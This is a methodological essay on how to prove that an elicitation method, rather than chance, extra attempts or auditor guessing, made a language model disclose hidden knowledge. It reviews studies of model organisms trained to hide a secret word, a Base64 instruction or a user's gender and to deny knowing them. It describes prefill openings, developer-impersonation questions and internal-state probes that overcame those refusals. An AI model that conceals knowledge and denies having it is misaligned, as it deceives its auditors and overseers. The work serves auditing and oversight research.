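# Showing that a particular elicitation method made an AI model reveal hidden knowledge

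## What the causal claim says and what else could explain a disclosure

In AI research, elicitation means getting a language model to show more than it does by default. Much of this work concerns ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, covers ways to draw out a model's abilities with better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A smaller line of work concerns hidden knowledge, which is information that a model can use in its answers but does not state when asked for it. An auditor, who may be a person or another model, tries to bring out that information by questioning the model, pressing it, retraining it or reading its internal states. If the model then states the secret, the auditor will want to credit the procedure for the disclosure, and so will anyone choosing a procedure for the next model.

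In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on questions about users' own health or lifestyle, with answers that all suited a user of one gender. No example stated the gender, and further examples taught the model to deny knowing it. The version trained on answers for women gave advice suited to a woman, but said it had no information when asked directly about the user's gender. The researchers then wrote the first words of the model's reply, leading up to the statement of a secret, and let the model continue. A smaller model acting as auditor read the result and had one guess, male or female. It guessed right more than 90% of the time.

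The forced opening deserves credit only if the auditor does worse without it on the same model and the same questions. Random guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the auditor's score without the opening should not be assumed to be zero. The improvement must also come from the opening words and not from something else that changed with them. Here, the researchers drew the forced replies at a temperature of 0 and the ordinary ones at 1 (temperature controls randomness), and the auditor read an additional reply, while the baseline auditor had only the original question and answer. Neither difference looks big enough to explain a result this large, since a second flat refusal would give the auditor no new information. Both would be much harder to dismiss if the gain were only five or ten points.

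### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, and adds it to the text. Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge at any token, and every later token is then chosen based on a different text. If a model states its secret once in fifty runs on average, a single run usually won't distinguish it from a model that never does.

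Temperature sets how randomly tokens are drawn. If z(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing i is proportional to exp(z(i)/T). At T = 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift weight towards the most likely tokens, and by convention T = 0 means always taking the most likely one. Changing the temperature alone can therefore change the disclosure rate. For example, a model that reveals a secret in a tenth of runs at T = 1 may never reveal it at T = 0.

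Even temperature 0 does not make a model repeatable in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes running one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open model, which produced 80 different texts. All the texts matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This happened because the server handled requests in batches whose size depended on other users' traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and the tiny differences in the sums can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the engineers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

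An auditor can intervene at several points in this process. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. Its wording alone can substantially change how often a model confesses. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) put the same 50 questions to 14 secret-keeping models under three system prompts and got average confession rates of about 4%, 7% and 22%. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. A prefill, like the forced opening in the gender case, is the start of a reply that the auditor writes and the model continues.

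Prefilling is a black-box method, meaning that it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, though not every commercial service allows it. White-box methods read or change the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. The gender model is a model organism, a term borrowed from biology for a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known secret or hidden behaviour. Because researchers already know what the model is hiding, they can check whether an elicitation method reveals it.

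### The effect of a method

The target model is the one under questioning, and the elicitation method is the procedure that someone wants to credit. A disclosure is an output, or a conclusion that the auditor draws from outputs, that correctly states the hidden knowledge. The effect of the method is then a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(disclosure | method) − P(disclosure | control)

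The method and the control are compared on the same target model and the same questions, and experimenters estimate each disclosure rate by counting runs. Suppose the secret is revealed in 45 of 100 runs with the method and 30 of 100 with the control. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, so reporting 45% as the effect would overstate it threefold. Success must also be defined the same way for both. If a run with the method counts as a success when any of ten replies contains the secret, each control run needs ten replies as well.

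What the difference measures depends on the control. In a medical trial, the control group may receive no treatment or a placebo. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a placebo as something the subject can't distinguish from the treatment but that lacks the ingredient whose causal power is in question. Elicitation experiments can include both kinds of control. The untreated control runs the same model on the same questions without the method. A sham control keeps the method's form, length and compute but drops the ingredient said to cause the disclosure. For a prefill, the sham might be an opening of equal length that doesn't lead towards any secret. Subtracting the untreated rate from the method's rate gives the effect of the whole method, while subtracting the sham rate gives the effect of the ingredient alone.

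### Running the same model twice

Medical trials need groups of patients because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same moment. Similarly, once a human witness has talked under pressure, an interrogator can't find out what that witness would have said without it. Asking again next week does not help, because the first session has changed the person. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) discusses such lasting changes as carryover effects. The usual remedy is to give some subjects the treatment first and others the control first, on the assumption that the carryover is symmetric and cancels out. That assumption fails for confessions, because a witness who has confessed cannot go back to having kept quiet.

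A language model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations starts each conversation from the same state, so an experimenter can run it with the method, discard the conversation, and run it again without the method. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a GPT model in place of human survey respondents, makes this point about simulated subjects in general. The experimenter can observe the same subject under any treatment, and the treatment's effect on that subject is the output with the treatment minus the output without it. If the method fine-tunes the target, the experimenter keeps a copy of the original weights and questions both versions.

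This advantage disappears if the model changes. Most outsiders reach commercial models through an API, a connection to the provider's servers, and the provider can change what runs on those servers without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 API endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, although users might have expected public weights to guarantee stability. An auditor who runs the control in March and the method in May may therefore be comparing two different models. Running the control and the method over the same days, in random order, largely removes the problem. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European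 Union, also advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider and all settings.

Some products store notes about past conversations, so the first run can affect the second unless the experimenter switches memory off or uses a fresh account. Long agent sessions are even harder to rerun fairly. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools. By the eightieth step, it has edited files, read web pages that may have changed since, and built up a long record of its own choices. To rerun that step fairly, the experimenter needs a saved copy of the whole environment, including that record, from which both arms of the experiment can start.

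### The average and the single case

Rerunning a model with and without a method can show that the method raises the average rate of disclosure, but not that it caused a particular disclosure. If a model states its secret in 30% of runs without the method and 80% of runs with it, some of the disclosures in the second group would probably have happened anyway, and we can't tell which ones from the transcripts.

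Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that rerunning a model after an intervention cannot show what a particular output would have been, because the rerun produces a fresh sample unrelated to the original. That requires holding the randomness fixed. They represent sampling as adding a separate random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total, which reproduces the model's usual probabilities exactly. From an observed text, they infer random numbers that could have produced it, then reuse them in the altered model. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same method to altered inputs.

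The answer for a single run depends partly on the assumed contest, which is a modelling choice. Two sampling mechanisms can give the same value for every probability an experiment could measure and still give different answers about that run. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) explains that without such an assumption, experimental data generally give only bounds on the probability that the treatment caused a particular outcome. For choosing between methods, the average effect is the right quantity anyway.

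### Rival explanations

When a model discloses something under a method, at least seven other things could be responsible:

1. The model would have said it anyway, which an untreated arm will reveal.
2. The method had more attempts, and a model that discloses in 10% of runs will do so at least once in ten runs about 65% of the time; the answer is an equal budget of attempts, questions and generated tokens in both arms.
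3. Any disturbance would have worked as well as this one, which calls for a sham control.
4. The auditor or its tool supplied the answer from its own knowledge or by guessing, and would do equally well with material from a no-secret model, a model as like the target as possible that never acquired the hidden knowledge.
5. The model invented a confession that happened to match, so the experimenter should press a no-secret model in the same way and count its "confessions".
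6. The judge, the person or model that decides whether a disclosure is correct, read vague answers generously after seeing which arm they came from; blinding the judge to the arm prevents that.
7. The method taught the model the information instead of revealing it, a possibility that the experimenter can test by keeping the information out of the training data and giving a no-secret model the same training.

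Several of these explanations can apply to one experiment. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, questioned Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen protests. The models sometimes told the truth when simply asked. In one model, ten ordinary replies per question together contained 26% of the relevant facts, and ten replies after fine-tuning on general honesty examples contained 73%. Extra attempts cannot explain the increase, because the number of replies was the same. The fine-tuning probably did not teach the model the facts either, because none of the training examples touched the censored topics. A generic disturbance to the model is harder to rule out, because fine-tuning on ordinary chat also made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty examples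 did. Filling the conversation with unrelated chat made them more truthful too.

An untreated arm does not protect against invented confessions, because a model with nothing to hide may also "confess" more often when the method puts it under pressure. Any invention that happens to match the answer key then raises the measured effect. Prasanna and colleagues checked for this by scoring the answers of a model with no planted secret against each of their 14 secrets. For 12 of them, the rate of matching confessions never exceeded 1.5%. For the other two, which concerned self-promotion and emotional bonds with users, it reached 16.5%. An invented confession can easily match secrets like these by accident because they resemble common suspicions about AI. When pressed for a goal, the model often made one up about maximising engagement or promoting its developer.

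*Spilling the Beans* (2025) measures false content another way, by counting how often a model under interrogation names a decoy, an objective it never had. Even a model specially trained to report its real objective named the decoy in 10 to 30% of interrogations.

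## Showing that the model has the knowledge and withholds it

An auditor who says a method made a model reveal hidden knowledge assumes that the model had the information before anyone applied the method and would have withheld it from someone who simply asked. If the model didn't have the information, its answer was a guess or an invention, and if it wasn't withholding the information, a plain question would have worked as well.

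Researchers need to show, without relying on the method they are testing, that the model has the knowledge and withholds it. Otherwise their argument is circular: they conclude that the model was hiding a secret because the method revealed it, and that the method works because it revealed a hidden secret.

### Ignorance, bias and withholding

A model that fails to state a fact may not know it, may know it and have trouble producing it, or may be holding it back. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, separate knowing from producing by looking at how a model ranks possible answers. For a question q such as the capital of France, they pair each correct answer ("Paris", "the city of Paris") with each plausible wrong one ("London", "New York"). A scoring function S uses the model to give every answer a number, and the model's knowledge is

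K(q) = share of pairs in which S(q, correct answer) > S(q, wrong answer)

A K of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The score can be external, computed from the model's token probabilities, or internal, computed by a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states. In this framework, a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks the answers clearly better than any external score.

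The researchers tried this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with three open models and 1,000 sampled answers per question. The probe beat the external scores in all three models, by an average relative margin of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Presumably nobody had trained these models to withhold such facts, so even a thousand failures to state a fact don't show that a model is withholding it.

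Sometimes a model fails to show what it knows just because it leans strongly towards one answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli asked a very small Qwen model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model answered "YES" every time, and was right 50% of the time because half of the conclusions were valid. But its score for "YES" exceeded its score for "NO" by more when the conclusion was valid. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the larger difference about 89% of the time. Moving the cut-off between "YES" and "NO" by a single number, fitted on other problems, raised accuracy to 81%.

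Four worked examples in the prompt raised the result from 50% to 82%, mostly by shifting the same cut-off. The information was already in the model's output scores, but an auditor could easily have recorded the 32-point gain as the work of an elicitation method that overcame concealment.

Villuri and colleagues propose a way to tell such situations apart when the model's answers carry no information. If the difference between the two output scores still ranks the cases well, the model is miscalibrated. If that difference is useless but a probe succeeds, something in the model's computation never reaches the output, which they call concealment. If both fail, there is nothing for the probe to recover. They got this last result when they asked the model to track long routes through a grid, and the probe scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

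"Concealment" in this sense doesn't imply a policy of secrecy, and a successful probe can also mislead. When models wrote free answers, ten visible features of the answer text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Results like those of Gekhman and colleagues would be more convincing if reported with that comparison. The problem is much easier with a planted secret, because researchers can compare the models from before and after the training.

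### The guessing game

The gender experiment grew out of a simpler one. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game based on Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret noun and never says it. The researchers required the model both to internalise the word and to conceal it.

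The word never appeared in the training conversations, because the assistant's hints avoided it and the simulated user always guessed wrong. The model therefore had to infer the word from the hints, and if it later reveals the word, it can't be repeating a training sentence.

To check that the models concealed their words, the researchers asked each model for its word in ten ways, and none revealed it. When asked trickier questions written by a stronger model, 17.5% of the models revealed the word at least once in ten attempts. To check that the models had internalised their words, the researchers gave the hints to a separate model, Gemma 3 12B, and asked it to guess each word. It guessed correctly at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the models, and 54.5% of all its guesses were right.

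The models could hardly have given such good hints without learning their words. But because the hints were so good, reading them worked better than the more elaborate methods in the study. The best tool for reading internal states found the word for 35% of the models with one guess per attempt and for 75% with five. Cywiński and colleagues played down hint-reading as a general strategy, because a model hiding an objective would probably not give clues. Their reasoning is plausible, but a word game can't test it.

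### Three secrets

In their October 2025 study, Cywiński and colleagues kept the secret word and added two other kinds of secret. They trained each family of models on one set of examples that required the secret and another that taught the models not to reveal it.

The secret-word models were again versions of Gemma 2 9B, and their secret words were "gold", "moon" and "cloud". Each model was trained on 300 conversations of hints and wrong guesses, plus 150 in which the user demanded the word and the assistant declined.

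Models in the second family, based on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, receive an ordinary question and a secret instruction in the same prompt. The instruction, which might be to answer in Polish or to write like a telegram, is written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. About 43,000 training examples taught the models to follow such instructions, and 5,000 taught them never to decode or reveal the instructions.

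The gender models from the earlier example trained on 500 tailored answers and 150 refusals. At first they often confused questions about the user with questions about themselves, so the researchers added 75 examples in which the assistant explains that it is an AI and has no gender. All three model families also trained on ten times as much unrelated chat.

To test whether the trained model knew the secret, the researchers gave each family a task that a model could do well only by using the secret. They ran the task on the untuned model, the trained model, and the untuned model with the secret in its prompt.

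- **Secret word:** the model had to think of any word and give a hint about it. GPT-4 rated 1,000 hints from 0 to 100 by how clearly they pointed to the secret word.
- **Encoded instruction:** the model answered ordinary questions under 20 instructions that had not appeared in training, and GPT-4.1 rated how well the answers followed them.
- **User's gender:** the model answered 400 two-choice questions, each with one answer that was right for a woman and another that was right for a man.

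The untuned models scored at or near chance, so general knowledge was not enough to do the tasks. The versions with the secret in their prompt show roughly how well a model does when it certainly has the information, and the trained models scored close to that level. If the trained models had scored only a little above the untuned ones, a failed elicitation method would have been hard to interpret, because the models might barely have learned the secret.

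The comparison is least clear-cut for the encoded instruction. Untuned Llama can already decode some Base64, so the trained model relies partly on an ability it had before the training.

Testing whether a model withholds its secret requires deciding what counts as revealing it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which also trains secret-word models, sorts replies into leaks (replies that contain the word), refusals, and everything else. Its "strict" models mostly refused under direct questioning, while its "cooperative" models rarely said the word but still gave hints. Both kinds literally keep the secret, but a good hint may let an auditor work out the word, which a refusal does not.

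### The auditor and its questions

Cywiński and colleagues asked two sets of questions. The "standard" questions are ordinary requests, such as for a hint or for advice on desk posture, and an auditor might infer the secret from the answers. The "direct" questions demand the secret, sometimes with tricks such as claiming to be a developer, and the model usually refuses to answer them.

The auditor was always smaller than the target model, to imitate a future in which people must use weaker models to check stronger ones. Gemma 3 4B audited the secret-word and gender models. The auditor for the encoded-instruction model was Llama 3.1 8B, chosen because it can't decode Base64. A more capable auditor could have read the secret from the prompt.

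Each auditor was told which kind of secret the target had (a secret word, an encoded instruction that it followed, or the user's gender). It then had one guess at the word or the gender, or five at the instruction. For the word and the gender, the score is the percentage of correct guesses. For the instruction, GPT-4 rated how similar each guess was to the real one, and the best of the five ratings counted. An instruction score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that the auditor got half of the instructions right.

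In the untreated arm, or input-output baseline, the auditor saw only one question and the target's reply. On direct questions, the auditor correctly guessed the word 1.1% of the time and the gender 50.5% of the time. These low rates are the evidence that the models withheld their secrets when asked.

Black-box methods gave the auditor another reply from the target. Besides using the forced opening described earlier, the researchers had the target write the user's next message, thinking training might have tied the secrecy to the assistant's role. They also tried filling the prompt with examples of assistants revealing secrets, raising the temperature, and adding random noise to the model's internal states.

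White-box methods gave the auditor a list of words or descriptions taken from the model's internal states. As a model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, the model converts these numbers into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies that final conversion to a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In one example, the model whose word was "gold" had hinted at something that is both a metal and a colour. The top token was "gold", followed by "Sorry", and "gold" appeared in several other languages further down. A related method skips the conversion and lists the tokens whose own numbers are most similar to those in the middle layer.

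A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands. Each feature ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. For the "gold" model, the active features included one with the description "references to valuable materials, particularly gold". Because some features are active in almost any text, the researchers ranked each feature f by

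score(f) = average activation of f × log(1 / how often f is active in general text)

The auditor then received either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens closest to them.

### What the methods added

The following results are for direct questions. They come from the revised version of the paper, which reports some results that differ from those in the first version.

| Information given to the auditor | Secret word (% correct) | Encoded instruction (similarity out of 100) | User's gender (% correct) |
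|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| + forced opening | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| + target writes the user's turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| + many examples of disclosure | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| + internal noise | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| + high temperature | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| + logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| + tokens most similar to internal states | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
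| + autoencoder descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| + autoencoder tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |

The two methods that write part of the target's text for it nearly solved the encoded-instruction and gender tasks but failed on the secret word. With a forced opening, the secret-word model seldom refused, but it usually named a wrong word, such as "secret". It occasionally gave the right word in another language, so the researchers tried asking for a translation. This didn't help by itself, but combining it with the forced opening worked far more often than the forced opening alone. The researchers suspect that training had suppressed the English word and left the knowledge intact. If so, the 4.3% result is weak evidence about whether the model knew its word.

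The exact wording of the opening also matters. For the gender model, the researchers tried ten openings, all announcing that the gender would follow, on a separate set of questions. Success ranged from 45% to 88%, and several openings did no better than chance. The researchers then measured the best one on new questions, which is fair, but the 95.5% in the table therefore reflects one well-chosen opening. An auditor who wrote a single opening without testing it could easily have concluded that the method fails. For the encoded instruction, all ten openings scored at least 98.

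Noise, high temperature and many examples never added more than ten points. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the small gains from noise and temperature to less coherent text, which sometimes contained a clue such as a gendered emoji. At other times, the model under noise or high temperature continued its usual task instead of answering the request for the secret, and so gave a hint or followed the hidden instruction.

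The white-box methods helped more, though the best tool differed from one secret to the next. Cywiński and colleagues explain their weaker results on direct questions by noting that a model can refuse without using its secret, which may leave little trace of it to read. This explanation fits the secret word, where the logit lens fell from 84% on standard questions to 4% on direct ones. It doesn't fit the other two secrets, where the internal readings did about as well or slightly better on direct questions. For those, the researchers took the readings from the question itself, at the encoded text or at words such as "my". The model processes the question before it writes a refusal, which may be why the secret was still visible.

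On direct questions about the secret word, having the target write the user's turn scored higher than any white-box method. The paper's summary ranks white-box methods first based on standard questions, for which the paper reports results only for white-box methods.

### Readings from the untuned model

A long list of words might help an auditor even if it contained nothing from the target's training. To check this, Cywiński and colleagues kept the same questions and replies but took the internal readings from the untuned model. The table below covers standard questions. In each pair, the first number comes from the trained model's readings and the second from the untuned model's.

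| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| + logit lens | 84.0 / 19.4 | 18.5 / 13.3 | 68.2 / 51.5 |
| + tokens most similar to internal states | 85.1 / 29.9 | 48.8 / 27.4 | 55.7 / 49.3 |
| + autoencoder descriptions | 62.4 / 19.0 | 19.9 / 6.0 | 85.4 / 50.0 |
| + autoencoder tokens | 84.7 / 8.9 | 35.0 / 14.2 | 57.6 / 42.4 |

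The untuned model's readings helped only with the encoded instruction, where one kind of reading raised the score from 23.7 to 27.4. The researchers attribute this gain to Llama's existing ability to decode Base64. For the secret word, the readings made the results much worse. The auditor's instructions probably contributed, since they described the tokens as often containing the secret word and as strong evidence when in doubt. A misleading list of tokens could then lead the auditor to disregard a hint it would otherwise have understood.

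This is good evidence that the useful readings came from what the target had learned. The target's list raised the auditor's score from 42% to 84%, while the same kind of list from the untuned model lowered it to 19%, so neither guessing nor the extra text can explain the rise. But for the encoded instruction, the auditor did worse with the target's logit lens readings and autoencoder descriptions than with the reply alone.

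The control doesn't show which tool is best. For the gender models, the auditor first picked out gender-related features when using the autoencoder methods, but guessed directly from the logit-lens tokens. The untuned model's descriptions led to 50% accuracy, so this extra step can't reveal a gender by itself, but it may explain some of the gap between 85% and 68%.

The reported results include no matching control for the forced openings. This matters little for gender, because half of the tested models had learned "male" and half "female", so an opening that always produced the same answer would score about 50%. The result for the encoded instruction is more open to doubt, because the untuned model might also decode the text in its prompt if its reply began with a promise to do so. The forced opening clearly overcame the trained refusal, but it is harder to say how much of the output depended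 on the training.

### Whether the secrets needed special methods

The auditor scored 42% on standard questions with no elicitation method, so a single hint was often enough to identify a model's secret word. Several hints would presumably work better, as they did in the earlier study. In that study, a forced opening also worked at least once in ten attempts for 70% of the models after three turns of play, compared with 15% at the start of a conversation. Cywiński and colleagues concede that a person or a capable model might uncover the secrets just by talking to the target for longer, and that this makes the need for special methods hard to establish.

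For gender, the low baseline reflects the choice of questions as well as the model's secrecy. The audit's standard questions were ones where gender rarely affects the best answer, which kept the baseline near 50%. One question in the possession test asks the model to choose the user's sex chromosomes from two options, and an auditor who asked the trained model this would normally learn the secret from its one-letter answer. The harder standard questions are still useful for comparing methods.

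Even a model that avoids the subject altogether may reveal its secret indirectly. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that a secret a model has been told to hide can influence the themes of its unrelated creative writing, and that a second model can then detect which of two candidates was the secret. To show that a secret could not be found without the elicitation method, an experimenter therefore has to try inferring it from ordinary output as well as asking direct questions.

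The white-box results depended on knowing where to look. The researchers read the gender at first-person pronouns, where they expected the model to store it, and the instruction at the encoded text. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret a model has wouldn't know where to look. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models to answer questions about another model's internal states. It uses the same three kinds of secret, and its questions also specify what to look for.

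All three secrets came from one round of fine-tuning on examples written for the purpose. Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets that emerge over longer and more varied training may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to read. The censored Qwen models that Casademunt and colleagues questioned help address that concern, since their secrecy came from a developer's own training.

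## Measuring what the model reveals without the method

A model that usually conceals a piece of knowledge may still reveal it occasionally without the elicitation method. The untreated arm measures how often this happens, and only disclosures above that rate can be attributed to the method.

### What stays the same

The two arms should differ only in the method being tested. If the method is a forced opening, both arms need the same model version, questions, system prompt, temperature and limit on reply length. If it is a higher temperature, only the temperature should differ. The same auditor should read both sets of replies, with the same instructions and the same number of guesses, because an auditor allowed two guesses at whether a user is male or female would always be right.

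Replies from an earlier project make a poor control because providers change their models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get four commercial models to reproduce whole books. They ran all their experiments between mid-August and mid-September 2025 to limit the effect of such changes. By the end of November, one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was gone from its developer's chat interface. If researchers wait to run the control until the method has produced a good result, the model may no longer be available.

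### Why one refusal is not a baseline

The same model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next, so a single refusal without the method is not enough to credit the method with a later disclosure. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to each of four fairly small open models, repeating each request 20 times across four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got more than one label. The share was still 5 to 12% at temperature 0, though some of that variation came from the labelling model rather than the replies.

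In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, a single reply agreed with the verdict from many replies 92.5% of the time. Most requests got the same label in all 20 runs, which raises the average. Requests involving copyright were far less stable, and for 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label. The percentages may not carry over to secrets, but an auditor with one reply can't tell whether the model refuses consistently or just happened to refuse that time.

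A model can refuse many times in a row and still have a sizeable disclosure rate. Twenty consecutive replies without the secret rule out only disclosure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% takes about 60 such replies.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt is independent and reveals the secret with probability q, then

P(at least one disclosure in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

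A model that leaks hidden knowledge in 5% of attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of leaking it at least once in 20 independent attempts.

| Disclosure rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Suppose that a method makes 20 attempts at each secret and reveals 70% of the secrets, while asking a plain question once reveals each secret 5% of the time. The method seems to add 65 percentage points, but asking the plain question 20 times would reveal about 64% of the secrets, so the method adds only about six points for the same number of attempts. Raising the success rate per attempt from 5% to 5.8% would be enough to get this result.

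The AI Security Institute's protocol lists generating several replies and choosing the best one as a separate elicitation technique. An experimenter who leaves this step out of the control may credit a prompt with gains that came from the extra attempts.

The formula applies to one question at a time, so using it on an average across questions can give the wrong result. If the model reveals the secret every time on 5% of the questions and never on the rest, the average rate is 5%, but 20 attempts at each question will still reveal only 5% of the secrets. The safest approach is to make 20 plain attempts at every question and count how many secrets the model reveals.

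### Probabilistic extraction

Researchers who study memorised training data face the same problem when they measure how readily a model reproduces a passage. They usually give the model the first 50 tokens, take the most likely token at each step, and check whether the output exactly matches the next 50. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this single attempt can miss text that ordinary sampling would soon produce. In one example, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row but ranked the 37th correct token second, so the single attempt departed from the passage there and did not return to it. With random sampling, the model produces the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

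Finding this percentage doesn't require thousands of samples. Researchers feed the model the real passage, read off the probability of each correct token given everything before it, and multiply these probabilities together. The product, p_z, is the chance that one attempt will reproduce passage z. Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts will produce it at least once with probability p or more:

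1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For the passage with a p_z of 16.2%, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of success.

The number of attempts can also change which model appears to leak more. On 10,000 emails from the training data, Pythia 1B reproduced more than GPT-Neo 1.3B in the single-attempt test, but with repeated sampling GPT-Neo reproduced more at every number of attempts. The number of attempts could likewise change whether an elicitation method or its control appears to reveal more.

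This calculation also works for a secret with a fixed wording, such as a single word, if the experimenter can see the model's token probabilities. But most secrets can be worded in many ways, and the probability of any one wording understates the total probability that the model reveals the secret. Ahmed and colleagues had no access to token probabilities for their commercial models. Without them, an experimenter has to draw samples and count how many reveal the secret.

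Counting a success when the secret appears even once also assumes that someone can recognise it. Hayes and colleagues defend this way of counting for credit card numbers, which a thief can check elsewhere. An auditor with 20 different candidates for a secret word often has no way to check which is right. It is then fairer to compare the auditor's final guesses after reading all 20 replies in each arm.

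### Chance matches and texts published after training

A model given enough attempts may produce a passage that it never saw. Researchers measure this false positive rate by repeating the test on texts that can't be in the training data. Hayes and colleagues compared emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B with unseen ones. For 4.4% of the training emails but only 0.3% of the unseen ones, the model had at least a 90% chance of reproducing the email within 500,000 attempts.

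A method for extracting memorized books can be checked on books published after the model's training data ended. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) counted a 50-token continuation as extracted if its probability, p_z, was at least 0.1%. They then tested Llama 3.1 models, whose training data ended in July 2024, on books published in 2025. In one of these books, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations, every continuation had a p_z more than a trillion times smaller than the threshold. The model had probably seen the exceptions in other texts, so they don't count against the method.

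Short matches are less trustworthy than long ones. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model reproduced ten-token continuations for 7.54% of the earlier passages and 1.84% of the later ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so chance could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Many secrets are shorter than ten tokens, which makes chance matches a greater concern for auditors. A secret such as "moon" has no publication date, so auditors would instead measure the false-positive rate on a no-secret model.

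The same researchers show why the untreated arm needs a realistic limit on attempts. They conclude that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, based on a comparison with a later book by the same author. Yet only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* has a good chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the remaining passages would take longer than the age of the universe to produce, even at a thousand attempts per second, so it would be absurd to say that the model would have disclosed them without the method.

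Results are especially hard to interpret when a measure combines many attempts with a generous definition of success. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made commercial models reproduce far more of certain books. For the novel *Gone Girl*, the measured share rose from 6.2% to about 35%. The measure pools 100 replies for each excerpt and counts any run of at least five words that appears anywhere in the book, after removing phrases copied from the prompt.

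In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that this measure searches about a hundred books' worth of text for short matches to one book. The prompts also contain detailed plot summaries, which supply many of the right names and events in the right order. The study includes no books published after training, so we don't know what the measure would give for a book the models had never seen. Some of the reproduced passages run to hundreds of words, and Cooper accepts those as memorised text. The fine-tuning therefore brought out memorised text, but the rise from 6% to 35% may overstate how much.

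### Questions chosen because the model refused them

Experimenters often ask each question a few times and drop the ones the model answers freely. This saves effort, but the screening replies can't also serve as the untreated arm.

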